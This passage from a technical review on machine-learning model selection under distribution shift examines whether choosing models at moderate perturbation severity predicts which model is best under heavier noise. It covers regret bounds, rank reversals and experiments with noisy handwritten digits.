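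*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models. It removes the part of each shifted score that performance on familiar data predicts, then measures how the remainders correlate across different shifted test sets. Developers of a graded split can do the same with their scores at s = 4 and s = 10. A strong remaining correlation would mean that the moderate scores contain information about heavy noise that the clean scores lack.

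### From artificial to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial perturbations carries over to natural shifts. The artificial conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, adversarial perturbations and photographs redrawn in other styles. The seven natural shifts used unmodified images, such as new photographs of the same classes and frames from videos. People had checked the labels of the natural test sets, and humans were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original, so unreadable images were unlikely to be the cause of the models' lower accuracy on the natural sets.

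Robustness to synthetic perturbations transferred little or not at all to natural distribution shifts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to the average corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Hardly any of these models had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which limits how strong a correlation could appear, but the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor, but training on those corruptions still gave no substantial effective robustness to new sets of photographs.

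Training on more varied data helped most, but only slightly. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 million images did not improve. Some artificial methods also helped on particular test sets. Adversarial training gave effective robustness on video frames, and a combination of two augmentation methods gave 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects.

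A good result on noisy digits at s = 10 therefore supports a claim about that kind of noise up to that strength, but doesn't show that the model will read digits photographed in poor light or written by a different population. The broader claim also requires a natural test set, preferably more than one, because results can differ between them. Results can also differ between benchmarks with the same purpose. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods' results on Waterbirds and NICO++, two benchmarks for misleading correlations, were negatively correlated.

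### Where the trend breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found one natural shift with no clear linear relation between accuracy on the original and shifted data. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals, models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on the same dataset for one to ten passes. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern vanished when they pooled the networks and kept only those trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse correlations to some extent. On such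 data, early stopping based on clean validation accuracy selects a checkpoint that is not the best one for the shifted data.

Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, accuracy before and after the shift rose together. With 50 per cent label noise, the two accuracies were inversely correlated among networks that had memorised every training label, and positively but more weakly correlated among those that had not. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, more training data improved accuracy before the shift but reduced it afterwards.

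*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) questions the positive trends, arguing that many benchmarks show the line because their shifts never make misleading features harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model that detected collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes used to treat them. A test set in which most patients with collapsed lungs still have tubes would reward that shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts and show that the line then disappears, but most of the leading datasets they checked still had the line. This is a serious objection to using those datasets to test for shortcuts, but a weaker one to a graded split meant to measure resistance to noise.

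An overall trend can also hide an opposite trend in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for groups of shifted images on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 of them. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart.

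The search was designed to find negative correlations, so the size of these groups is weak evidence of how often a hospital would encounter such a group by chance. But the researchers tested the groups on models that were not used in the search. The most frequently misclassified images gave correlations near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The effect also varied by dataset, and in PACS, the photographs and drawings used earlier, the largest such group had only 250 of 3,929 images.

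### What to report

Since no single number captures a curve or predicts every ranking, developers should publish enough for readers to check the choice:

- every candidate's accuracy at the clean, moderate and heavy levels on the same test digits, along with the validation score that decided the choice
- the oracle choice, meaning the candidate with the highest accuracy at s = 10, and the selection regret
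- the candidate that clean validation would have chosen, and its regret
- the accuracy of people or a specially trained network at s = 10
- the uncertainty from test items and from training seeds, the random starting points of training.

Model C's accuracy is 99 per cent on clean data, 93 per cent under moderate perturbation and 20 per cent under heavy perturbation, while model D's is 91, 70 and 49 per cent. C scores higher on both clean and moderately perturbed validation data, so the moderate noise did not change which model was selected and brought no benefit here. A reader could not tell this from the 29-point regret alone.

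To measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test digits, developers can resample the digits with replacement many times and recalculate the scores each time. They should compare the models on the same samples and keep all noisy copies of a digit together, because those copies are not independent. This is enough to support a claim about one frozen network, but for a claim about a training method, developers also need to train several networks from different seeds.

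Measured regret tends to be too high because the best of many test scores is partly luck, just as in validation. Even if all the candidates were equally good, the top scorer would usually beat the chosen model by chance, so regret would appear positive when it was really zero. Developers can avoid this bias by finding the oracle choice on one half of the test digits and comparing it with their chosen model on the other half. The estimate can then be negative, which means the oracle choice did worse than the chosen model on the second half.

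## When a choice at moderate severity holds at heavy severity

Developers can measure selection regret only after testing every candidate under heavy perturbation, but they can work out beforehand what would make it small. Regret depends on how much the candidates differ in the accuracy they lose between the validation and test severities, not on how much they lose overall.

### A bound on the regret

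Let v be the validation severity and t the higher test severity. The degradation of model h is the rise in its error between them:

D_h = R_h(t) − R_h(v).

Write ĥ for the chosen model and h* for the candidate with the lowest error at t. Every model's error at t is its error at v plus its degradation, so the regret has two parts:

R_ĥ(t) − R_h*(t) = [R_ĥ(v) − R_h*(v)] + [D_ĥ − D_h*].

If developers knew the errors at v exactly, the first bracket could not be positive, because they chose the model with the lowest error there. In practice they estimate each error from a finite number of images. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε. The true error of ĥ is then at most ε above its estimate, which is no higher than the estimate for h*, which in turn is at most ε above the true error of h*. The first bracket is therefore at most 2ε, and

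selection regret ≤ D_ĥ − D_h* + 2ε.

If all the candidates lose the same amount of accuracy between v and t, the best one at v is still the best at t. For example, if two models misread 10 and 12 per cent of digits at v and both lose 50 points, they misread 60 and 62 per cent at t, and the choice is still right. If the first model loses 5 points and the second only 1, they misread 15 and 13 per cent, so the choice is wrong even though both models still work fairly well.

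This also gives an exact condition for a rank reversal. Suppose that model A leads model B at v, so that R_B(v) − R_A(v) is positive. B is better at t exactly when

D_A − D_B > R_B(v) − R_A(v),

which means that A's extra degradation is larger than its lead.

Developers cannot calculate the bound in advance, since they don't know h* or the degradations. They can only assume a limit on how far the degradations of any two candidates differ, and this may be too pessimistic. For example, models that follow an accuracy-on-the-line trend can lose very different amounts of accuracy without changing rank.

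*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024), which deals with data that change over time, similarly concludes that developers can make a nearly optimal choice between two models if they accurately estimate the gap between the models' errors. If that estimate is off by at most 2 points, the chosen model's error is at most 2 points higher than the other's, however badly the developers have misjudged each model's own error. In a graded split, the gap at v serves as the estimate of the gap at t.

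### A constructed example with three models

In this constructed example, three classifiers each use a single feature to predict a class y, which is either −1 or +1. The feature equals y plus a Gaussian error, and each classifier predicts the sign of its feature. Its accuracy is Φ(1/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

- Model A uses a fragile feature, which is very exact on clean data but absorbs all the added noise. Its accuracy is Φ(1/√(0.16 + s²)).
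- Model B uses a sturdier feature, which is less exact but absorbs only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. Its accuracy is Φ(1/√(0.36 + 0.0625s²)).
- Model C uses a feature that the noise doesn't affect. Its accuracy is Φ(1.25) at every severity.

Severity here is measured on a continuous scale unrelated to the eleven levels of the noisy digits. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Severity s | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
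|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 95.2 | 89.4 | A |
| 0.3 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 89.4 | A |
| 0.6 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 89.4 | B |
| 1.5 | 74.0 | 92.1 | 89.4 | B |
| 3 | 62.9 | 85.1 | 89.4 | C |

Suppose the test severity is 1.5 and there is no sampling error. Validation at 0 or 0.3 picks A, which scores 74.0 per cent in the test, a regret of 18.1 points. Validation at 0.6 picks B, the best candidate, which scores 92.1 per cent. Raising the validation severity from 0 to 0.3 does not help, because A and B are equally accurate at about s = 0.46, where 0.16 + s² = 0.36 + 0.0625s², and only validation above that severity picks B.

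With clean validation, A loses 25.4 points by s = 1.5 and B loses 3.1, so the bound on the regret is 22.3 points. The actual regret is 4.2 points smaller because A leads B by that much on clean data.

If the test severity is 3, validation at 0.6 also fails. It leads developers to choose B, which scores 85.1 per cent, over C, which scores 89.4. The curves for B and C cross at about s = 2.12. C is the worst of the three at 0.6, so more data at that severity would not lead developers to choose it. The moderate validation set is still useful, because it reduces the regret from 26.5 points with clean validation to 4.3.

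### How many validation images are needed

At s = 0.6, B leads A by only 3.0 points, so A may score higher by chance on a small validation set. Choosing A would then lower the score at s = 1.5 by 18.1 points, six times the loss at the validation severity.

*Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) describes this amplification with a number ρ, the transfer exponent. If a model's error at v is higher by e than that of the best model at v, its error at t is higher than that same model's by at most c·e^(1/ρ), for some constant c. When ρ = 1, the excess grows at most c-fold, and c must be at least 6.1 in the example. When ρ = 2 and c = 1, a model that is 1 percentage point worse in validation can be 10 percentage points worse in the test. A second quantity measures how much higher the error at t is for the best model at v than for the best model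 at t. More validation data cannot reduce this difference.

Developers score A and B on the same images, and only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly help to separate them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the chance of detecting a real difference depends on its size, the number of test items and how often the models agree. A formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) combines the three. Let p be the share of images on which exactly one model is right and n the number of images. The smallest difference that a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level will detect with 80 per cent probability is roughly

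δ = (1.960 + 0.842)·√(p/n), which gives n = 7.85·p/δ².

If A and B make their mistakes independently, exactly one of them is right on p = 12.7 per cent of images. With δ = 0.0298, the developers need about 1,120 images. If the models often misread the same images and p is only 6 per cent, the developers need about 530.

Picking the better model takes fewer images than showing a significant difference. If the two models make mistakes independently, about 380 images give B a 95 per cent chance of outscoring A. With 100 images, A comes out ahead roughly one time in five. Validating close to a crossing needs many more images. At s = 0.5, B leads by only 0.8 points, and the significance test needs about 13,500 images.

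When the number of items is fixed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest detectable difference before deciding whether the evaluation is worth running. In its worked example for language models, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one lowers that difference from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent. Scoring each digit under several draws of noise, as suggested earlier, also lowers the smallest detectable difference.

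### Shared and unequal losses in real data

*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) compared up to seven forecasting models on nine shifts. In traffic forecasts for one group of road sensors in Los Angeles, two pretrained models had errors about 20 per cent higher than for the other sensors. The other models also did worse on this group than on the whole test set, but the ranking of all seven stayed the same.

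In San Diego, the models ranked differently on weekends. Over the whole test period, the pretrained model Chronos-2 had an average error of 21.7 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 27.9 for a simple historical average. On weekends, Chronos-2's error was 26.1 and the historical average's was 21.6. Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on weekdays and fifth on weekends. Using weekend validation data would have prevented the mistake of choosing Chronos-2 for weekends, because the historical average did better than both pretrained models on the weekend validation data, as it did on the weekend test data.

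The size of the shift was a poor guide to whether a choice held. Bishi and colleagues measured it by the distance between the distributions of raw traffic readings. In San Diego, the distance was 142 between peak and off-peak hours and 55 between weekdays and weekends, yet the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was higher for the off-peak shift (0.87) than for the weekend shift (0.33). Part of the reason is that the pretrained models rescale each stretch of readings before forecasting, so a change in the general level of traffic increases the distance without necessarily making the forecasts worse.

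Nagarsekar and colleagues, who require validation to keep the candidates in roughly the right order, also tested how the size of a shift affects that order. They left the validation data unshifted and moved the deployment molecules further and further from the training molecules. For a measure of how well molecules pass through cells, the mean squared error of the chosen model rose from 0.35 to 0.83, while the rank correlation between validation and deployment fell only from 0.52 to 0.40. For lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.59 and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.64. Most of the added difficulty was therefore shared by the candidates.

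The researchers also tried to make validation fail. Their networks predicted how cells respond to drugs, and for drugs absent from training the rank correlation was only 0.19. They moved the examples that all the networks did poorly on into deployment and the easier ones into validation. The correlation rose to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another, because the networks did poorly on broadly the same examples. This test is circular, since the networks' errors determined the split, but it shows that harder examples need not change which model is best.

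A ranking of models that holds under one shift may not hold under another. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 networks on data from a Norwegian hospital to classify images from swallowed capsule cameras. The ranking on Norwegian images agreed substantially with the ranking on German images but only weakly with the ranking on images from a hospital in Delhi. The German and Delhi rankings also agreed only weakly with each other, so the German images would have been unreliable validation data for Delhi. Differences in how doctors label the images may explain some of the disagreement. The bound on regret applies to one pair of conditions, and a small difference in degradation for that pair is not evidence about other pairs.

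### Choosing by properties of the network

If validation data rank the candidates in the wrong order, developers might examine the networks themselves. One long-standing idea is that a network generalizes better if its training loss hardly changes when its parameters move slightly. Nagarsekar and colleagues measured this with the top curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes in the steepest direction. They also devised a measure that needs less computation, the average squared output of the hidden units on training examples. They expected both measures to be most useful where validation was least reliable.

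The researchers repeated the experiment 20 or 30 times for each task, each time selecting one candidate by each method. The table gives the median deployment error (mean squared error), excluding networks in which more than half the hidden units were inactive. The units differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | Best candidate | Chosen by validation | Chosen by low activity | Chosen by low curvature | Random choice |
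|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new structures | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 |
| Cell permeability, new structures | 0.445 | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Drug response, new drugs | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Amylase (an enzyme) | 1.47 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Protein cores, fitter variants | 20.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 |

Neither measure was a reliable replacement for validation. On the protein cores, where validation was barely better than a random choice, choosing for low activity did no better than validation, and choosing for low curvature did much worse. Among networks of one fixed size, those with higher curvature had lower deployment errors, the opposite of what the idea predicts. Choosing the smallest network gave an error of 22.1, better than validation, because the small networks' other settings, which were effectively random,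 happened to be closer to the best ones. Small size was not itself the reason, since the best candidates were wider.

The apparent success on amylase shows how such measures can mislead. Before the exclusions, choosing by low activity beat validation in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical network it picked, 99.8 per cent of the hidden units were inactive, and the predictions were almost the same for every protein variant. Predicting the training average gives a low squared error on this task, but it doesn't help find a good variant. After the exclusions, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

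In the planned comparison of four tasks, combining the activity measure with validation lowered the error on three but raised it on the protein cores, where it did worse than validation alone in 22 of 30 repetitions. After the exclusions, the increase in error on the protein cores remained significant, but only one of the three improvements did.

On most tasks, the activity measure was positively correlated with the generalization gap, which is deployment loss minus training loss. But a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher deployment loss if its training loss is higher. Suppose one model has a training loss of 0.3 and a gap of 0.2, and another has a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3. Even if the gap were measured perfectly, selecting the model with the smaller gap would give the first model, whose deployment loss is 0.5, over the second, whose deployment loss is 0.4.

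*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results on small photographs with added corruptions, but for selecting a small gap rather than high accuracy. On a scale from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst, average regret was 0.13 for a measure related to curvature, 0.18 for clean validation accuracy and 0.39 for a random choice. The intervals for the first two overlapped widely. Clean validation loss scored 0.44, no better than chance, so the choice between accuracy and loss mattered more than the choice between accuracy and curvature.

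These experiments leave room for other measures and larger networks, since Nagarsekar and colleagues used small networks without pretraining.

### What a second validation severity adds

Validating at two severities shows how one model's lead over another changes as severity increases. In the constructed example, A leads B by 4.2 points at s = 0 and by 2.6 at s = 0.3. A straight line through these two leads reaches zero at about s = 0.82. B actually overtakes A at s = 0.46, but the line correctly puts B ahead at s = 1.5. Developers who extrapolated to that severity would choose B, even though A led at both severities they tested.

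The same method fails for B and C. B leads C by 5.7 points at s = 0.3 and by 5.3 at s = 0.6, and a straight line through these leads reaches zero at about s = 4.7. The line therefore puts B ahead at s = 3, but C overtakes B at s = 2.12.

The developers could solve this problem if they knew the shape of the curves. If they knew that B's accuracy has the form Φ(1/√(a + bs²)), they could convert its accuracies at 0.3 and 0.6 into error variances of 0.3656 and 0.3825. Dividing the difference by the change in s² gives b = 0.0169/0.27 = 0.0625, and then a = 0.36. These values give the correct crossing with C. But the developers cannot learn the form of the curve from two points, and the calculation is sensitive to sampling error. B's accuracy falls by only 0.39 points between the two levels, and the standard error of that fall is 0.31 points with 10,000 separate images at each level.

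Developers can add a second severity of an artificial perturbation without extra labels, because they can apply both severities to the same images. They need to decide beforehand how to combine the scores. Otherwise, if one model leads at the higher severity and another leads after extrapolation, they could choose whichever model they prefer.

### Why a later crossing remains possible

Even if developers know every candidate's error exactly at a hundred severities below t, the model they choose may not be the best at t. Above the highest of these severities, its error could climb steeply while a rival's stays level, making the rival better at t. The error curves would still fit all the measurements, and they could be continuous and never fall as severity rises. Measuring at more severities below t only shortens the interval in which the rival can overtake the chosen model.

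Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explain in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that data do not determine a function outside the observed range without further assumptions about the function. They assume that a derivative of the function, such as its slope or the rate at which its slope changes, is no more extreme outside that range than inside it. This lets them calculate upper and lower limits for the function's values there.

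In the constructed example, C overtakes B at s = 2.12, but the earliest crossover that developers would consider possible depends on which derivative they limit. Suppose they know the whole curves of B and C from s = 0 to s = 0.6, where B's lead shrinks by at most 1.7 points per unit of severity. If they assume that it never shrinks faster, they will wrongly conclude that C cannot catch up before about s = 3.7, because B's lead is actually shrinking by 4.6 points per unit at s = 2. If they limit the second derivative instead, they will correctly conclude that C cannot catch up before about s = 2.0. Choosing B would then be safe for a test at 1.5 but not for one at 3. The developers could not determine from data below s = 0.6 which assumption was true.

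Hanneke and colleagues prove a related limit for developers who choose between classes of models, such as narrower and wider networks, and may have a few examples from the target conditions. No procedure using only the samples can always match one that knows in advance which class transfers best, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, the examples that would show which class transfers best are so rare that there is at least a 7/8 probability that the samples contain none.

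Knowing how a perturbation acts can sometimes justify extrapolation. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) study experiments that switch off genes in cells. They assume that each perturbation shifts the average of some hidden variables and that these shifts add up. Under further technical conditions, they prove that data on some perturbations determine the results of any linear combination of them. Experiments on two genes separately can then predict the effect of switching off both, but not of switching off a third. A stronger dose of a known perturbation is also a linear combination, so its effect can be predicted too. The guarantee doesn't cover the noisy digits, because Gaussian pixel noise widens the spread of the pixel values instead of shifting their average.

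## An experiment with eleven levels of image noise

The noisy digits come from an experiment that Li and colleagues ran and presented at a workshop on distribution shift in 2023. They wanted to know whether the models that do best under moderate noise are still the best when the noise gets slightly or much heavier.

### Design

Li and colleagues left 30,000 training digits clean and added noise at s = 1 to another 30,000. They kept a fifth of each group for validation, so the validation data had only those two noise levels. They tested the models on 10,000 other digits, each at all eleven levels.

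They compared ordinary training with more than 20 specialised methods, using the code from DomainBed, the test suite described earlier. They mostly used a small network with four layers and about 370,000 parameters, but also tried two larger designs, EfficientNet-b0 with 5.3 million parameters and ResNet-50 with about 25 million. In the main comparison, they trained 20 models with each method, varying the random starts and hyperparameters.

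The researchers then picked the three models from each method with the highest accuracy at s = 4 and tested them at s = 5 and s = 6. The digits at s = 4 and s = 6 come from the same originals, which breaks the rule that no source item may appear in two partitions. This overlap probably helps the selection, since a model that happens to suit these people's handwriting keeps that advantage at every level. The overlap is therefore unlikely to explain why some choices failed.

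### Choosing at s = 4

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the three selected models, with the spread among them after the ± sign.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Small network, s = 4 | Small network, s = 6 | ResNet-50, s = 4 | ResNet-50, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 77.8 ± 2.8 | 26.5 ± 5.0 | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 54.8 ± 14.6 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 1.9 | 85.4 ± 3.7 | 26.6 ± 13.2 |
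| CAD | Discourages features that reveal the noise level | 94.1 ± 1.0 | 58.6 ± 4.0 | 78.8 ± 19.6 | 30.5 ± 13.1 |
| VREx | Penalises unequal losses at the two training levels | 90.1 ± 1.7 | 53.4 ± 6.4 | 64.6 ± 1.7 | 17.4 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | Seeks features with the same relation to the label at both levels | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 38.0 ± 11.3 | 95.7 ± 0.8 | 56.6 ± 6.8 |
| IB-IRM | IRM with a limit on how much the features vary | 86.1 ± 5.6 | 54.6 ± 13.3 | 91.0 ± 2.9 | 30.1 ± 12.3 |
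| RSC | Hides the features the network relies on most | 84.3 ± 4.6 | 39.6 ± 7.1 | 88.4 ± 4.0 | 39.2 ± 8.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | Penalises large outputs | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 35.7 ± 2.1 | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 6.0 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the harder training level | 74.0 ± 1.7 | 29.9 ± 8.4 | 82.4 ± 9.0 | 30.5 ± 10.4 |

Every method lost a lot of accuracy. The small network with ordinary training was already down to 47.7 per cent at s = 5. From s = 4 to s = 5, the noise's standard deviation rises by a quarter and its variance by more than half, so whether this is a slight increase, as Li and colleagues call it, depends on the measure used. By s = 6 the variance is 2.25 times what it was at s = 4.

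The best method for the small network also changed. CAD led Mixup by 0.9 points at s = 4 but trailed it by 5.4 at s = 5 and by 10.6 at s = 6. Developers who chose CAD would therefore have a selection regret of at least 10.6 points at s = 6, averaged over the three models. CAD's lead at s = 4 was no larger than the spread among its own models, so another round of training could easily have put Mixup first. At s = 6, however, the gap was more than twice the larger of the two methods' spreads.

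With ResNet-50, spectral decoupling led ordinary training by only 0.4 points at s = 4, which is 40 digits in 10,000, but by s = 6 its lead had grown to 21.7 points. Choosing the top scorer at s = 4 would have been right, while a developer who treated the two as equal and chose the simpler method would have had a much less accurate model at s = 6. The size of the gap at s = 6 is uncertain because the three models given ordinary training differed so much from each other at that level.

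The ranking of the nine methods stayed mostly the same between s = 4 and s = 6. With the small network, only four of the 36 pairs of methods changed order, and each pair was adjacent in the ranking. With ResNet-50, six pairs changed order and one ended in a tie. Changing the network had a much bigger effect. At s = 4, 25 of the 36 pairs were in the opposite order with ResNet-50 than with the small network, with CAD dropping from first to eighth and VREx from third to last. These results are poor evidence that any one method resists noise better than another in general.

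Ordinary training ranked second of the nine methods with ResNet-50 at s = 4 and third at s = 6. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) discuss other studies in which ordinary training matched or beat specialised methods. They attribute this to hidden confounding, where an unmeasured variable affects both the inputs and the labels, and the distribution of that variable changes. This can hardly explain the results here, because the researchers added the noise regardless of which digit the image showed.

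### Was s = 4 better than clean data?

A second set of results groups the models by the noise level used to choose them. The next table compares the small network's accuracy, in per cent, at s = 6. The columns may average different numbers of models, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Chosen at s = 0 | Chosen at s = 1 | Chosen at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.9 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
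| Mixup | 49.5 | 51.8 | 69.2 |
| CAD | 26.4 | 27.9 | 58.6 |
| VREx | 18.6 | 15.0 | 53.4 |
| IRM | 12.7 | 13.3 | 38.0 |
| IB-IRM | 36.6 | 34.5 | 54.6 |
| RSC | 15.3 | 13.8 | 39.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 14.1 | 20.8 | 35.7 |
| GroupDRO | 15.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

For all nine methods, choosing at s = 4 instead of on clean digits raised accuracy at s = 6, by 14 to 35 points. Average accuracy rose from 22 to 45 per cent. This strongly supports validating on moderately perturbed data, at least when the test uses the same perturbation and is not much more severe.

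Light noise was nearly useless for choosing models. Choosing at s = 1 raised the average by less than a point, and even at s = 2 the chosen models reached only 17.1 per cent with ordinary training and 53.6 per cent with Mixup. This is probably because all the models were close to perfect on such easy digits. On clean digits, the nine methods scored between 99.1 and 99.5 per cent, so a difference of ten digits in 10,000 could determine which model was chosen.

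Validation on clean digits would have led developers to pick Mixup, which scored 99.47 per cent against 99.37 for ordinary training. Mixup was the right method, but the selected models would have scored only 49.5 per cent at s = 6. With validation at s = 4, developers would have picked CAD, the wrong method, yet scored 58.6 per cent, because the better choice of settings and random starts within CAD outweighed the error in choosing between methods. If ten more clean digits had been classified differently, clean validation could have led to ordinary training and a score of 12.9 per cent.

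The small network performs too poorly at the highest noise levels to allow much comparison. Models trained in the ordinary way and chosen on clean digits did no better than guessing from s = 7 onwards, and the Mixup models scored 21.4 per cent at s = 10. In a graded split for networks of this kind, s = 6 would be a better test level than s = 10.

### Curves for models chosen at the test level

Li and colleagues also selected the five best models at each noise level from across all the methods and plotted their degradation curves. The models that did best under mild noise often did much worse than others under strong noise. The best models at s = 4 lost more than 10 per cent of their accuracy by s = 5. The larger networks behaved similarly, although their leading models differed less from each other under strong noise.

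The same pattern appeared in the darkened, grainy CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier, so it is less likely to be specific to handwritten digits. However, both sets contain small images with artificial perturbations.

These curves use oracle selection, because the models labelled as best at s = 10 were chosen by their results at s = 10. Different models lead at different severities, but developers with data only up to s = 4 couldn't have identified the models that lead at higher severities. Another set of curves has the same limitation, because it follows the three models from each method with the best results at their own worst noise level. In those curves, some specialised methods were as brittle as ordinary training, while others did better than ordinary training under heavy noise but much worse at other levels.

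Chance in the selection of test digits has little effect on any of these comparisons, since the standard error on 10,000 digits is only 0.4 points for a model with an accuracy of about 78 per cent. Variation between training runs matters far more. The 20 models from each method differed in both hyperparameters and random starts, so the two effects can't be separated using the spreads. This is a problem for someone who wants to know which settings to use next time, though it hardly matters when choosing a single finished network.

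### Why models failed

Li and colleagues think that the brittle models relied on local detail, such as a short piece of stroke, and failed once the noise destroyed it. At s = 0 and s = 1, fine detail is still an excellent guide, so nothing pushes the network to use the digit's overall shape, as in the earlier example of telling 3s from 8s.

To check this, the researchers used GradCAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. They applied it to the best ordinary model and the best CAD model, ranked by accuracy at each model's worst noise level. Both models were highly accurate on clean digits. The highlighted areas suggested that the ordinary model used local features and the CAD model used more of the global structure.

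This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to two models and a handful of random digits at s = 0 and s = 7. Highlighting an area also doesn't show which property of that area the network used. The researchers chose the two methods because they were the worst and best at s = 10. If CAD reliably taught networks to use global structure, one would expect it to help ResNet-50 too, but ResNet-50 did worse with CAD than with ordinary training at both s = 4 and s = 6. Spectral decoupling, which helped ResNet-50 most, was only sixth of the nine with the small network at s = 4.

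If the account is right, there should be a breaking point at which the fragile features stop being useful. Li and colleagues argue that where it falls depends on the task and the kind of shift, so it could come much earlier or later than it does for the digits. Validation just below that point would favour the fragile features, and developers could not tell from the scores how close it was. Adding more noise levels to the training data reduced the problem but fell far short of removing it.

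### Training on heavy noise and testing on mild noise

The reverse experiment trained ordinary models on clean data plus one perturbed level and tested them at every level, averaging results over 20 models. For noise, training on a strongly perturbed level generally helped at milder levels too. A developer who can obtain very noisy digits may therefore need few mildly noisy ones.

The results were different for rotation, where adding strongly rotated digits to the clean training data made the models better under strong rotation but could make them worse at the smallest angles than models trained without rotation. Two networks of very different sizes gave largely the same result, and specialised methods helped only a little.

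The two scales probably differ because the coarse shapes that survive heavy noise are also present in a clean digit, so a network that learns to use them can use them at every noise level. Rotation moves the strokes, so learning to read a digit turned by 80 degrees may not help with one turned by 20. For graded splits with rotation, a good score at the heavy end does not guarantee a good score in the middle, so developers should report both.

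### Pretrained networks

Li and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks from CLIP. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using either clean digits or digits at s = 0 and s = 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

| Network | Pretraining | Classifier fitted at | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
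|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0 | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 35.9 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0 and 1 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 90.2 | 33.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0 and 1 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 86.3 | 41.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 0 | 98.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 25.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0 | 98.8 | 89.7 | 71.2 | 31.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 0 and 1 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 58.4 |
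| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0 and 1 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 91.5 | 45.0 |

Faint grain hardly troubles a person, but it lowered the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy by about 43 points. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on clean digits was equally good at s = 0, but the gap between the two was more than 40 points wider at s = 1. Fitting the classifier at s = 1 as well removed most of the loss at that level and much of it at s = 2, but not at s = 4.

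The table also shows a clear rank reversal. With classifiers fitted at s = 0 and s = 1, the ImageNet ResNet-50 beat the CLIP ResNet-50 by 3.9 points at s = 2, was about even with it at s = 3 (62.9 and 63.0 per cent), and trailed it by 8.1 points at s = 4. Choosing a network by validation at s = 2 would have favoured the wrong one for a test at s = 4, even though the difference at s = 2 was several times the spread between repeated runs. The ImageNet vision transformer beat the CLIP one at both s = 2 and s = 4.

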